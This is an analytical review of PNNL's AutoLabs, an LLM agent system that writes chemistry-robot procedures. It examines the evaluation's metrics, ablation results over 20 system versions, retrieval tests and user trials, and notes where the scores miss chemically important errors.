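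The reference procedure doesn't account for the volume of benzoic acid, which is a solid. In the vial with the most benzoic acid, it adds 651 mg to a full 2,000 microliters of liquid. At a density of about 1.27 g/mL, the solid has a volume of roughly half a milliliter. If it all dissolved, the vial would hold about 2.5 mL, and the combined concentration would be around 3.2 M instead of 4 M. Benzoic acid is also only slightly soluble in water, so much of it would probably stay solid. An AutoLabs procedure that followed the system prompt and allowed for this volume would match the request more closely than the reference does, but would get a worse score.

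### Timing each vial (Experiment 5)

Experiment 5 uses the same reaction to study how quickly four alcohols react with acetic acid. The ratio is always 1 to 1, so the methanol vials have the same recipe as the middle row of the table above. Each row of the plate has one alcohol, and its six vials react for 15, 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 minutes at 80 °C.

The chemistry is easier than in Experiment 4, but the robot's heating station keeps a whole plate at one temperature, so heating the plate and adding an ordinary waiting step would make all 24 vials react for the same time. The reference procedure instead prepares and caps the vials in Plate 1, heats Plate 2, and uses vial timers and transfers to give each vial its own time on the hot plate. The last two steps stop the stirring and cool Plate 2.

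Of these details, the request includes only the temperature and the six times. A model has to recognize that "6 time points" means moving vials between two plates, then write the moves in the right order with the right labels.

### Matching the steps

Two correct procedures can use slightly different names for the same chemical, so the scoring program first matches generated steps to reference steps. It reduces every step to an action, a parameter and a plate. For example, "Add methanol (uL) to vials in Plate 1" becomes "Add | methanol | Plate 1". The program does not compare amounts at this stage.

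The program then calculates a distance between every generated step and every reference step. If the action or the plate differs, the distance is infinite. Otherwise, it is the Levenshtein distance between the two parameters, which is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. For example, the distance between "propanol" and "1-propanol" is 2. If the distance is above 5, the program replaces it with a penalty of one million. Finally, it finds the set of pairs with the lowest total distance.

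This method works well for spelling differences, but different chemicals can have similar names. "Methanol" and "ethanol" are one letter apart, so if AutoLabs prepared the calibration samples in ethanol, every step would still match. Models are unlikely to make that mistake because they can copy the name from the request. The robot's "StirRate" and "VortexRate" settings are exactly five changes apart, which is within the limit, so a procedure could use the wrong kind of mixing and still match.

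Longer names have the opposite problem. The reference for Experiment 3 lists "aqueous ammonia", and "28% ammonia" is seven changes away, even though the second name is more precise and one of AutoLabs' tools needs the percentage. The paper doesn't explain whether steps with these two names can still be matched when neither has a better match.

The plate also has to match the reference. Someone could reasonably split Experiment 3 over two plates of 4 mL vials, with one copy of the 24 reactions on each. That would satisfy the robot's limits, but half of its 34 steps would be on Plate 2, where the reference has no steps.

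### Precision, recall and F1

Once the program has paired the steps, three scores describe how well the two lists agree. Precision is the share of generated steps that have a match in the reference, and recall is the share of reference steps that AutoLabs found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{generated}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{matched}}{\text{reference}}$$

The F1 score combines them in a kind of average (the harmonic mean) that is low if either one is low:

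$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Panapitiya and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a generated procedure for Experiment 3 that has extra ammonia additions and lacks the stirring commands and the cooling step. If such a procedure adds the ammonia in three steps instead of one, it has 16 steps, and 14 of them match steps in the 17-step reference. Precision is then 14/16, or 0.875, recall is 14/17, or 0.824, and F1 is about 0.85.

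These five mistakes have different consequences. Adding the ammonia in three portions wastes a little time, while failing to stir the reaction may change the yield, especially when some of the ingredients don't mix with water. F1 gives every step the same weight, so two unnecessary additions lower the score about as much as two missing stirring commands.

F1 also depends on how closely a model's choices match one expert's. A procedure for Experiment 3 with only the eleven additions, the heating and the wait would cover everything in the request but score 0.87. Some of the missing steps are real omissions, since the system prompt requires caps before heating. But the prompt lets the model decide whether to stir, with vortexing preferred when the user hasn't specified a method.

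The sensible two-plate version of Experiment 3 would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A chemist might prefer this version, but it would score much lower than the procedure without any stirring.

### The order of the steps

F1 is the same whatever order the steps are in. To measure order, the team used the Spearman correlation, which compares the positions of the matched steps in the two lists. If *n* is the number of matched steps and *d* is the difference between a step's positions in the two lists:

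$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

A value of 1 means the order is identical, and −1 means it is exactly reversed. Swapping the first two of four steps puts each of them one position off, so the correlation is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

The correlation was high in nearly every experiment, but it averaged only 0.61 in Experiment 3. The reference adds water and ammonia first, while the models usually added them last. Panapitiya and colleagues judged both orders scientifically valid. When they moved water and ammonia to the end of the reference's additions and recalculated, the average rose to 0.93.

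Under the formula, a procedure with all 17 steps in the second order has a correlation of only 0.75 with the original reference. If it also lacks the stirring and cooling steps, the correlation falls to 0.56, because the misplaced additions make up more of the list. The first average, 0.61, falls between these two values, so the order of water and ammonia could account for nearly all of the apparent disagreement.

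The team wrote the second order after looking at what the models produced, which makes it easier to get a high score. Still, the decision seems reasonable, and the references themselves are inconsistent about water, which goes in second in Experiment 4 and last in Experiment 5. It would be better to have chemists decide before the test which steps can change places.

That distinction matters because a harmful change can have almost no effect on the correlation. If a procedure for Experiment 3 put the 480-minute wait before the heating step instead of after it, the robot would stir the vials at room temperature for eight hours, heat them to 60 °C and immediately start cooling them. The experiment would fail, but F1 would be 1 and the correlation would drop only to 0.998, far less than it drops for the harmless change in when to add the water.

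Panapitiya and colleagues treat the correlation as a secondary measure, mainly because the order of many steps doesn't affect the result. They recommend asking experts about procedures that differ from the reference.

### Errors in the chemical amounts

To check the amounts, the program pairs the chemical names in the same way as the steps and adds up how much of each chemical goes into each vial. If a chemical appears in only one of the two procedures, its amount in the other is zero. The program then calculates the normalized root-mean-square error, or nRMSE:

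$$\text{nRMSE} = \frac{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{N}\sum_{c,v}\left(X^{\text{gen}}_{c,v} - X^{\text{ref}}_{c,v}\right)^2}}{\max(X^{\text{ref}}) - \min(X^{\text{ref}})}$$

Here *X* is the amount of chemical *c* in vial *v*, and *N* is the number of combinations of chemical and vial. For example, if the reference has 100 microliters of water in one vial and 200 in another, and AutoLabs has 110 and 190, both errors are 10 microliters, so the root-mean-square error is also 10 microliters. Dividing this by the range of the reference amounts, 100 microliters, gives an nRMSE of 0.1.

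The formula uses one sum and one range for the whole experiment, and the supplement lists solids in milligrams next to liquids in microliters, so the calculation appears to pool milligrams and microliters as if they were the same unit. The published results fit this. If a model treats the 1 percent stock in Experiment 2 as pure ethylene carbonate, the pooled nRMSE is 0.38. One such mistake in ten otherwise perfect runs would give an average of 0.04 with a standard error of 0.04, and two would give 0.08 with a standard error of 0.05. Panapitiya and colleagues report exactly these pairs of values for Experiment 2 in the supplement.

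Because of pooling, errors in small amounts of solid barely change the nRMSE. In Experiment 1, the naphthalene ranges from 5 to 50 mg, while the methanol is close to 10,000 microliters in every vial. If AutoLabs halved all the naphthalene, the root-mean-square error would be 9.7, which divided by the range of 9,991 gives an nRMSE of about 0.001. Yet every calibration sample would have half its stated concentration, and a chemist who relied on these samples would get readings twice as high as they should be.

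The figures in the table below come from applying the published formulas to altered copies of the reference procedures. These figures are not in the AutoLabs paper, and they assume that the scoring code works as the paper describes.

| Change to the reference procedure | Effect on the experiment | F1 | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exp. 1: half the naphthalene | Calibration is wrong by a factor of two | 1.00 | 0.001 |
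| Exp. 1: half the methanol | Samples are about twice as concentrated | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Exp. 2: half of every lithium salt | All 24 electrolytes are wrong | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Exp. 2: 1% stock treated as pure | Almost no additive | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| Exp. 4: no sulfuric acid | No catalyst, so the reaction is much slower | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Exp. 4: less water, to allow for benzoic acid | Closer to the request | 1.00 | 0.04 |
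| Exp. 5: water added in three portions | Slightly slower preparation | 0.94 | 0 |
| Exp. 5: every timer set to 15 minutes | No information about reaction times | 1.00 | 0 |

The nRMSE is good at detecting the mistake with the diluted stock, which affects hundreds of microliters. It is much less useful for salts, catalysts and other ingredients that matter in small amounts. Leaving out the catalyst in Experiment 4 gives a lower error than correctly allowing for the volume of benzoic acid. A low average nRMSE therefore shows that the large volumes are about right but provides little evidence about the small ones.

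One alternative is to calculate the percentage error for each chemical separately. Halving the naphthalene would then count as a 50 percent error, the same as halving the methanol, and the units would no longer matter.

The paper also doesn't explain how the program handles the arrangement of the vials. Taken literally, the formula compares each vial with the reference vial in the same position, so the right mixtures in different positions would count as errors. But the supplement reports an average nRMSE as low as 0.01 for Experiment 4, where the reference alternates between acids from one vial to the next in a pattern that a model would be unlikely to produce. The team therefore probably corrected for position.

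The nRMSE also appears to leave out transfers between vials, since its description covers only chemicals that the robot adds directly. In Experiment 4, 100 microliters go from each reaction vial to its HPLC vial. If AutoLabs transferred 10 microliters instead, every sample would be ten times too dilute, but the score would not change.

### Errors in temperatures, speeds and times

The preprint had no numerical score for the robot's settings. In the journal paper, Panapitiya and colleagues added one because, as they point out, F1 can hide errors that affect safety and make an experiment hard to reproduce. They calculated the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference from the reference, for heating temperatures, stirring rates, vortexing rates and delays:

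$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum \left|x^{\text{gen}} - x^{\text{ref}}\right|$$

If AutoLabs converts "overnight" to 12 hours, for example, the delay is 720 minutes instead of 480, an error of 240 minutes. The average covers only settings that appear in the generated procedure, so the team counted missing settings separately.

Some of these errors are only differences in preference. If a model set the vortex speed for the calibration samples to 1,000 revolutions per minute instead of the expert's 500, its error would be 500, although the samples would probably mix just as well.

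The four settings scored by mean absolute error don't include the vial timers. This is a serious omission for Experiment 5, whose purpose is to compare six reaction times. F1 measures only whether a timer step exists, and nRMSE covers only chemicals. AutoLabs could therefore set every timer to 15 minutes and still get a perfect score on all three metrics.

### A small set of tests

The five experiments are a small sample of what chemists might want from Big Kahuna, and Experiments 4 and 5 share a reaction. All five came from one laboratory, and Rock-Torcivia notes that the evaluation involved only one instrument. PNNL ran each version of AutoLabs ten times on each experiment, which shows how much its answers vary for the same request but not how it would do on other experiments. The requests also state most amounts and temperatures, while a chemist new to the robot might write something much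 vaguer.

None of the scores measures chemical hazard. Experiment 3 heats concentrated ammonia overnight, which releases ammonia gas. A procedure that left the vials uncapped would miss only one of 17 steps, for an F1 of 0.97 and an nRMSE of zero. Capping the vials makes pressure build up inside, and a chemist would want to know whether the vials and caps can withstand it. The reference procedure caps the vials, so AutoLabs gets full marks for doing the same, whether or not the system accounts for the pressure.

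## Automated tests of twenty versions of the system

PNNL built 20 versions of AutoLabs and had each one write ten procedures for each of the five experiments, 1,000 in total. A program handled the user's side of every conversation. It submitted the request, and whenever AutoLabs asked a question or asked for approval, it always replied, "Please use your best judgment and proceed." The exchange continued until AutoLabs had produced a complete list of steps and finished any self-checks. The scoring program then compared the list with the reference procedure.

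This is an ablation study, in which researchers remove or replace parts of a system to find out which ones matter. *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation* (Kumar, Kumar and Lagun, 2026) explains that chemistry needs such studies because a laboratory system combines a language model with tools, control software and people. Researchers can credit its results only to the whole combination unless tests show which parts produced them. The review lists AutoLabs among the systems that connect decision-making software to laboratory equipment.

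The fixed reply made 1,000 runs practical, but it answers no questions and approves every plan, including wrong ones. If AutoLabs sensibly asks whether the naphthalene is a powder, it gets no information and no credit for asking. The scores therefore depend partly on how well AutoLabs guesses what the request leaves out. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge this and say they used the automated tests only to pick promising versions before trying the system with people.

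### How the versions differ

The team started with five combinations of agents and models. "Reasoning" in their names refers to o3-mini, the reasoning model.

| Combination | Agents | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, no reasoning | One | GPT-4o |
| Single agent, full reasoning | One | o3-mini |
| Multiple agents, no reasoning | Supervisor and five sub-agents | GPT-4o |
| Multiple agents, partial reasoning | Supervisor and five sub-agents | o3-mini for the agent that understands and refines the request, GPT-4o for the rest |
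| Multiple agents, full reasoning | Supervisor and five sub-agents | o3-mini |

No version has a single agent with partial reasoning, because one agent can't divide its work between two models. The 20 versions come from testing each of the five combinations in four set-ups: without tools or checks, with tools only, with tools and guided checks, and with tools and unguided checks.

The simplest version is a single GPT-4o agent that has no tools but still receives the long system prompt. Panapitiya and colleagues describe it as "essentially functioning as a vanilla LLM chatbot", but a chemist who typed the same request into an ordinary chatbot would not have the prompt's rules and limits. The tests therefore don't show how much AutoLabs improves on an ordinary chatbot.

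Every version did well on Experiment 1, the calibration samples. The team found four common kinds of error in the harder experiments. AutoLabs added solvent in more steps than necessary, which wasted time but still produced the right mixture. It miscalculated volumes when a chemical came as a diluted or percentage solution, which made the mixture wrong. It also left out heating, stirring and capping steps, and sometimes used different units from the reference.

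### Reasoning models and the diluted additive

Switching from GPT-4o to o3-mini had the largest effect on the chemical amounts. The average nRMSE fell by 75 percent with a single agent and by 83 percent with multiple agents. The effect on the steps was much smaller, with the average F1 for a single agent rising from 0.785 to 0.814. GPT-4o usually listed most of the right steps, but often with the wrong quantities.

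The clearest case is Experiment 2, where GPT-4o tended to treat the 1 percent stock of ethylene carbonate as pure. This error leaves almost no additive in the vials, so a chemist trying to compare six concentrations from 0 to 1 percent would instead be comparing six that are all close to zero.

The system prompt in the preprint by Panapitiya and colleagues has a rule against this mistake. If the tests used this prompt, GPT-4o made the mistake despite the rule, and adding more chemistry to the prompt might not have helped.

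The results with partial reasoning suggest that the difficulty was in interpreting the request rather than in the arithmetic. In those versions, o3-mini only clarifies the request, and GPT-4o does the calculations, apparently correctly in nearly every run of Experiment 2. The supplement lists an nRMSE of 0.04 for the version without tools or checks, with a standard error of 0.04, which is what one such mistake in ten runs would produce. With tools and guided checks, the nRMSE was 0.00.

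The abstract of the journal paper gives a larger figure for the benefit of reasoning, a reduction in nRMSE of "over 85% in complex tasks". These are the reductions that the team reports:

| Comparison of GPT-4o with o3-mini | Reduction in nRMSE |
|---|---|
| Single agent, average | 75% |
| Multiple agents, average | 83% |
| Single agent, Experiment 2 | 82% |
| Multiple agents, Experiment 2 | 89% |
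| Single agent, Experiment 4 | 60% (from 0.25 to 0.10) |

Only the 89 percent reduction supports the headline. It comes from one experiment, which PNNL rates as low to medium in difficulty, and from a single misunderstanding that either happens or doesn't. If that misunderstanding causes nearly all the error in Experiment 2, an 89 percent reduction means it happened about a ninth as often, not that each calculation became nine times more precise. "About 75 to 83 percent on average" would better summarize the whole study.

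### Why partial reasoning produced better steps

Using o3-mini in every agent (full reasoning) gave the most accurate amounts, with an nRMSE of 0.03, compared with 0.09 when only some agents used it (partial reasoning). Partial reasoning produced more accurate steps, with an average F1 of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for full reasoning.

The two were nearly equal on settings such as temperatures and stirring rates, with F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.79. They differed on the steps that add chemicals, where precision was 0.87 with partial reasoning and 0.74 with full reasoning, so about a quarter of the additions the o3-mini agents wrote had no match in the reference.

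When the team read these unmatched steps, most turned out to be water that o3-mini had split into several additions. The supplement counts the extra water steps in Experiment 5:

| Set-up | Partial reasoning | Full reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No tools or checks | 0 | 26 |
| Tools | 0 | 24 |
| Tools and guided checks | 0 | 6 |
| Tools and unguided checks | 26 | 24 |

These counts presumably cover all ten runs, so 26 extra steps is two or three per procedure. Experiment 5 has four alcohols, and each leaves room for a different volume of water. A model that added the water separately for each alcohol would write three extra steps.

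According to the paper's text, guided checks were the exception among the partial-reasoning versions, but the table and a later passage in the journal paper show that the exception was unguided checks.

The extra water steps in Experiment 5 can explain only part of the difference in precision. If they were the only unnecessary additions, they would lower the five-experiment average by about 0.03, but the difference is 0.13. The rest must come from the other experiments, which the table doesn't cover.

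Splitting the water takes the chemist a little more time but doesn't harm the chemistry. The team still calls it "a concerning pattern" because o3-mini didn't follow the system prompt's instruction to add each chemical in as few steps as possible. The same prompt contains the rule about capping vials before heating, and ignoring that rule would matter much more.

### One agent or several

Panapitiya and colleagues find that the nRMSE of the full-reasoning version with multiple agents is 83 percent lower than that of the single GPT-4o agent. In the journal paper, but not in the preprint, they call this "clear empirical evidence for the necessity of sophisticated multi-agent architectures".

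The comparison can't support that claim because it changes the model as well as the number of agents. Other averages from the same study make it possible to separate the two:

| Version (average of four set-ups) | F1 | nRMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GPT-4o | 0.785 | about 0.16 |
| Single agent, o3-mini | 0.814 | about 0.04 |
| Multiple agents, o3-mini | 0.80 | 0.027 |

The two approximate values follow from the team's reported percentages. Changing only the model accounts for 75 of the 83 percentage points of error reduction. Dividing the work among several o3-mini agents lowers the remaining error by about a third, from 0.04 to 0.027, but also lowers F1 slightly.

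With GPT-4o, dividing the work among several agents seems to have made almost no difference to the error in the amounts. The team reports the same 83 percent reduction in error whether it compares against one GPT-4o agent or several, so both setups must have had about the same error.

The best average F1 of all 20 versions, 0.87, also came from a single agent, running on o3-mini with tools and guided checks. Multiple agents may help get amounts right, but they aren't necessary for a good list of steps.

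The team used several agents to keep the model from losing track of its instructions in long conversations. The automated conversations give the design little chance to help with this, because each consists of one request and a series of identical replies. The results therefore don't show that using several agents was a mistake. A better test would have a user revise an experiment many times before asking for the final steps, and would compare one agent with several on the same model.

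### When the calculation tools helped

Agents running on o3-mini rarely called the calculation tools, so the team measured the tools' effect only in versions where GPT-4o ran all or most of the agents. The team also left out versions with checks, because the checks might have corrected errors before they were counted.

Tools generally reduced the error in Experiments 4 and 5. Both requests specify a total concentration and an acid-to-alcohol ratio, and one of the tools does exactly the calculation they require. The team suggests that this match made it easy for the model to choose the right tool.

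In Experiment 3, tools made the amounts less accurate, largely because the agent gave the percentage tool the name "ammonia" instead of "28% ammonia". Panapitiya and colleagues don't give the resulting concentration, but if the tool assumed pure liquid ammonia, with a density of about 0.68 g/mL, it would calculate 40 M instead of 14.73 M. For a reaction that needs 3 M, the robot would then add 75 microliters instead of 204, and the vial would have little more than a third of the intended ammonia.

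The team concludes that researchers should study how the number of tools and their descriptions affect a model's choices. A simpler remedy for this particular error would be to give the tool a separate, required field for the percentage, so that it could reject a call that left the field empty.

Other mistakes in the partial-reasoning versions also involved moving numbers from one place to another, so reliable arithmetic inside a tool doesn't prevent them. In Experiments 3 to 5, agents passed the wrong inputs to tools, used units that didn't match the reference, or left calculations unfinished.

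The versions with full reasoning had tools available but seldom used them, so their low errors are mostly evidence about o3-mini's own calculations.

### What the checks improved

Guided checks, which look for one kind of error at a time, mostly improved the steps. They raised F1 in the full-reasoning versions and for a single agent on GPT-4o. With several o3-mini agents, they cut the extra water steps in Experiment 5 from 24 to 6.

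Unguided checks, in which o3-mini reviews the whole procedure, mostly improved the amounts. Compared with the versions without tools or checks, nRMSE fell by 37 percent for the single GPT-4o agent and by more than 50 percent for the other four combinations. But F1 also fell, because the reviewing model split the water into extra additions.

Every version with checks also has tools, so the improvement in amounts over the simplest set-up includes whatever the tools contributed. Comparing these versions with the tools-only set-up would isolate the effect of the review process.

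The results are also hard to interpret because unguided checks bring o3-mini into versions that otherwise run on GPT-4o, and the rest of the study shows that a reasoning model helps a lot with amounts. The team acknowledges that this probably played "a decisive role". But the error also fell by more than half in the versions that already used o3-mini throughout, which suggests that checking itself helps somewhat. Running both kinds of check on the same model would give a clearer answer.

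Guided checks can help with amounts too. The version with the lowest average nRMSE of all 20 used them. PNNL didn't test a version with both guided and unguided checks. In such a version, an unguided review could correct the amounts, and the guided efficiency check could then merge the split water additions, but this would take more computing.

### Retrieval from past experiments

The team also tested retrieval, which adds relevant documents to a model's input, in two partial-reasoning versions, one without tools or checks and one with tools and guided checks. With retrieval, the agent that refines the request received three procedures from similar past experiments. Each cell below gives the score without retrieval, then with it.

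| Experiment | F1, no tools or checks | nRMSE, no tools or checks | F1, tools and guided checks | nRMSE, tools and guided checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.99 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 → 0.75 | 0.04 → 0.05 | 0.85 → 0.84 | 0.00 → 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.82 → 0.75 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.79 → 0.82 | 0.07 → 0.12 | 0.90 → 0.86 | 0.01 → 0.03 |
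| 5 | 0.67 → 0.73 | 0.09 → 0.04 | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.06 → 0.06 |
| Average | 0.77 → 0.81 | 0.04 → 0.04 | 0.86 → 0.84 | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Retrieving past procedures improved the steps of the simpler version but made the better version slightly worse. Adding tools and guided checks improved F1 more than retrieval did, and also reduced the error in the amounts.

The settings for Experiment 5, where each vial needs its own heating time, improved most consistently. Their F1 score rose from 0.49 to 0.63 in the simpler version and from 0.57 to 0.65 in the other. A past procedure can show a model how to write timed transfers between plates, which is hard to work out from a description.

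More than half of the increase in nRMSE in the better version comes from Experiment 2, where its error rose from 0.00 to 0.08, with a standard error of 0.05. Two mistakes with the 1 percent stock in ten runs would produce these figures. Perhaps one of the past procedures used a pure additive and the agent followed it, though the paper doesn't examine the cause.

The preprint and the journal article describe these results differently, although the journal's averages match the preprint's tables. In the preprint, Panapitiya and colleagues wrote that F1 rose by 6, 12, 4 and 9 percent in Experiments 2 to 5 for the simpler version of the system. They called the improvements inconsistent but did not mention that most scores fell for the other version, which only the supplement shows. Their account in the journal is fairer because they call the results mixed, report the losses, and suggest that past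 procedures can bring in irrelevant or conflicting instructions. In both papers, they recommend retrieving the robot's standard operating procedures as a next step, and those might work better than procedures for other experiments.

### Settings that the request leaves out

AutoLabs was much more reliable with settings that the request stated. In Experiments 1, 2 and 4, where the request gave the waiting time in minutes, it left out at most about 3 percent of the waits. In Experiment 3, where the request gave only "overnight", it left out 22 percent.

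When AutoLabs included a wait in Experiment 3, its length differed from the reference by an average of 340 minutes. Some of this error may only reflect different interpretations of "overnight," since a model that took it to mean 14 hours instead of the expert's eight would be off by 360 minutes. Omitting the wait is more serious, because the reaction would have almost no time at 60 °C.

Similarly, when a request mentioned vortexing without giving a speed, AutoLabs usually included the step but chose a different speed from the expert's.

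The most common omission was cooling. When the request didn't ask for cooling, about half of the heating settings were missing. AutoLabs probably left out far more than half of the cooling steps, because the reference procedures in Experiments 2, 3 and 5 each have two heating settings, one to heat the plate and one to bring it back to 25 °C. A system that always heated the plate and never cooled it would miss exactly half of the settings.

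The supplement fits this second interpretation. The reference for Experiment 2 has six settings: cap, stir, heat, wait, cool and stop stirring. A procedure with five of them would have an F1 of 0.91 for settings. The simpler version with retrieval averaged 0.91 with a standard error of 0.00, so all ten runs apparently left out one setting. In Experiment 3, the version with tools, guided checks and retrieval averaged 0.67, again with a standard error of 0.00, which is the score for a procedure that caps, heats and waits but never stirs or cools.

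Without a cooling step, the capped vials of ammonia in Experiment 3 would stay at 60 °C after the planned eight hours, until the software or a person turned off the heat. The reaction would continue, so the results would no longer reflect the intended reaction time.

Panapitiya and colleagues suggest that the prompts lack details such as suitable ranges for shaker speeds and incubation temperatures. The prompt in the preprint does give limits for heating, stirring and vortexing, but it has no typical values and no rule about cooling. In Experiment 4, where the chemist asked for cooling to 25 °C, AutoLabs almost never left it out. Adding one sentence to the prompt that tells the agents to cool the plate after heating, unless the user says otherwise, might therefore prevent most omissions of the cooling step.

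### Tokens and cost

The team also measured token use. With a single agent, o3-mini used 24 percent more tokens than GPT-4o, but the multi-agent versions that included o3-mini used significantly fewer than the one that ran only on GPT-4o.

The reason seems to be how often the agents handed work to each other. GPT-4o agents tended to do this more before producing a final list. The o3-mini agents made fewer handoffs, mainly to the agents for calculations and vial arrangement.

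Self-checks increased token use considerably, so the best-scoring versions were also expensive to run. The paper doesn't report costs in dollars, and token counts can't be converted directly because prices vary by model. Even so, an extra review probably costs less than a robot run that wastes a day and a plate of chemicals.

### Choosing the best version

Panapitiya and colleagues conclude that the best version overall uses multiple agents, o3-mini throughout, tools and guided checks. Its average nRMSE of about 0.03 was the lowest of the 20, and the team describes its F1 as high.

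The supplement casts some doubt on this choice. In the retrieval tables, the partial-reasoning version with the same tools and checks has an average nRMSE of only 0.016 and an F1 of 0.86 without retrieval. That nRMSE should have made it the version with the lowest error. The retrieval tables and the main results therefore can't come from the same runs scored in the same way, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If the tables come from a separate set of runs, the ranking of the top versions may depend on which set the team used.

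The averages also hide rare but serious failures. In Experiment 5, that partial-reasoning version had an average nRMSE of 0.06 with a standard error of 0.06. The two numbers are equal when one run in ten is badly wrong and the other nine are nearly perfect, so one procedure probably had an nRMSE of around 0.6. For comparison, leaving all the water out of Experiment 5 would give an nRMSE of 0.36. A chemist who receives a single procedure would want to know how often AutoLabs produces an unusable one, but the paper reports average scores instead of the share of procedures that were fit to run.

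The abstract also reports an F1 above 0.89 on "challenging multi-plate syntheses". Experiments 4 and 5 both use two plates, but in the supplement, the partial-reasoning version with tools and guided checks had an F1 of 0.90 in Experiment 4 and only 0.75 in Experiment 5, which is more complicated.

PNNL also used the same five experiments to choose the best version and to score it. With 20 candidates, part of the winner's lead is probably due to luck. A few new experiments, written after the team chose a version, would give a better estimate of how well it performs.

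### The age of the models

GPT-4o and o3-mini were old models by December 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, four months before the journal paper appeared. Business, enterprise and education customers could use it in custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help pages. By then, OpenAI had also removed the later GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT. The January announcement left GPT-4o available to developers for use in their own programs.

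No rerun of the tests with newer models appears to be public. In its June news release, PNNL said only that AutoLabs is built on "an OpenAI model".

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3-mini is therefore of limited use to a laboratory choosing a model now. Newer reasoning models would probably make fewer mistakes with diluted stocks and chemical amounts, and they might need less help from multiple agents and checks. They could still leave out the cooling steps, because neither the requests nor the prompt mentions them and the model has to infer what the expert wants. PNNL could test this by repeating the 1,000 runs with newer models, since it already has the requests, the reference procedures and the scoring method.

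## Tests with expert and non-expert users

In the automated tests, AutoLabs got the same reply to every question it asked, telling it to use its best judgment. To see what happens when people answer its questions, PNNL repeated the five experiments with four users, who all co-wrote the paper.

### How the two trials worked

Three of the users were data scientists or software engineers, who stood in for people with minimal knowledge of chemical experiments. Each produced a procedure for all five experiments. Panapitiya and colleagues had them answer AutoLabs' questions but not volunteer corrections. For example, a user could say whether the naphthalene was a powder if AutoLabs asked, but could not point out that the procedure left the vials uncapped. The aim was to find out how much clarifying an ambiguous request helps when the model still supplies most of the chemistry.

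The fourth user was Heather Job, the engineer who operates Big Kahuna. Her instructions were to get the most accurate result she could by answering questions and correcting mistakes in the steps or calculations.

| | Automated tests | Non-expert trial | Expert trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who replied to AutoLabs | A program | Three people | One person |
| Answered its questions | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corrected its mistakes | No | No | Yes |
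| Procedures per experiment | 10 | 3 | 1 |

Job knew more than the other users and also had permission to correct what she saw, so either her knowledge or that permission could explain any advantage in her results. A data scientist with the same permission might also have noticed a missing cap.

The users apparently worked with the version that had done best in the automated tests, which includes guided checks.

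### The scores

The team charted F1 and nRMSE for each experiment but published no table of the values, and the supplement has detailed scores only for automated runs. The team reports that Job's procedures had better F1 and nRMSE scores than the others in most experiments. It also reports that the non-experts' procedures were less accurate than the automated ones for "simple to moderately difficult" experiments, which are Experiments 1 to 3 by PNNL's ratings.

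Panapitiya and colleagues call Job's improvements significant, but with one procedure per experiment, nobody can tell how much her results would vary if she tried again. They are more careful about this in the journal version than in the preprint. They add that results from a single user "do not support broad conclusions about expert-level performance", and they change the preprint's claim that the gains confirm the value of a human partner to say "potential value".

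### Why answering questions might make a procedure worse

The team expected the non-experts' scores to be close to the automated ones. It attributes the drop to vague or mistaken answers, which can produce worse results than leaving the choice to the model. This is plausible. For example, AutoLabs sometimes asks about the physical state of a chemical, and a language model is more likely than a software engineer to correctly identify propanoic acid as a liquid at room temperature. If the user answers wrongly, the model may then follow that answer.

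But several other explanations fit the result equally well, and the simplest is chance. Suppose one procedure in ten contains a serious error, whoever is using AutoLabs. Three users then have a 27 percent chance of getting at least one bad procedure for a given experiment, and if they do, at least a third of their procedures are bad instead of a tenth. The F1 scores also vary by chance. In the supplement, a similar version of AutoLabs averaged 0.82 on Experiment 3, with a standard error of 0.03 over ten runs. If three users' procedures varied as much as those ten, the two averages would have to differ by roughly 0.12 to be distinguishable from chance.

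PNNL had also picked this version because it scored well on the same five experiments, so a new set of procedures would tend to score lower even if the users' answers made no difference. This matters if the team compared the users' results with the runs it had used to pick the version, and the paper doesn't mention new runs for the comparison.

Easy experiments also leave little room for improvement. That similar version had a perfect F1 on Experiment 1 in all ten automated runs, and a user's answer can only lower a perfect score or leave it unchanged.

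Longer conversations are another possible explanation. The team had already found that AutoLabs loses track of its instructions in long exchanges, and real answers may lead to more discussion than a stock reply does. In that case, the non-experts' procedures would contain extra mistakes, such as missing caps, that were unrelated to anything they said.

The transcripts could help distinguish between these explanations. If most of the additional errors follow directly from a user's answer, the team's explanation is right, and an easy fix would be for AutoLabs to offer "I'm not sure, please decide" as a reply to every question. The automated tests already show roughly how well it does with that answer.

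### The expert's account

Job also gave a description of each session, which is more informative than the scores because it shows what she had to do.

**Experiment 1 (calibration samples).** Job called the performance flawless and did not have to intervene.

**Experiment 2 (battery electrolytes).** AutoLabs calculated the contents of the vials correctly, including the diluted additive. But it did not combine the additions of lithium hexafluorophosphate into one step, although Job asked repeatedly and it did so for other compounds. She thought the problem was specific to that chemical, but the wording of the request may be a better explanation, because lithium hexafluorophosphate is the only salt with two loadings. The split does not harm the electrolytes. If using two steps instead of one were the only error, F1 would be 0.96.

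**Experiment 3 (imine synthesis).** AutoLabs arranged all 48 reactions on the plate correctly on the first attempt, but it left liquid densities out of its calculations. Job saw a note about the omission in the output table and asked for a correction, and AutoLabs recalculated every volume.

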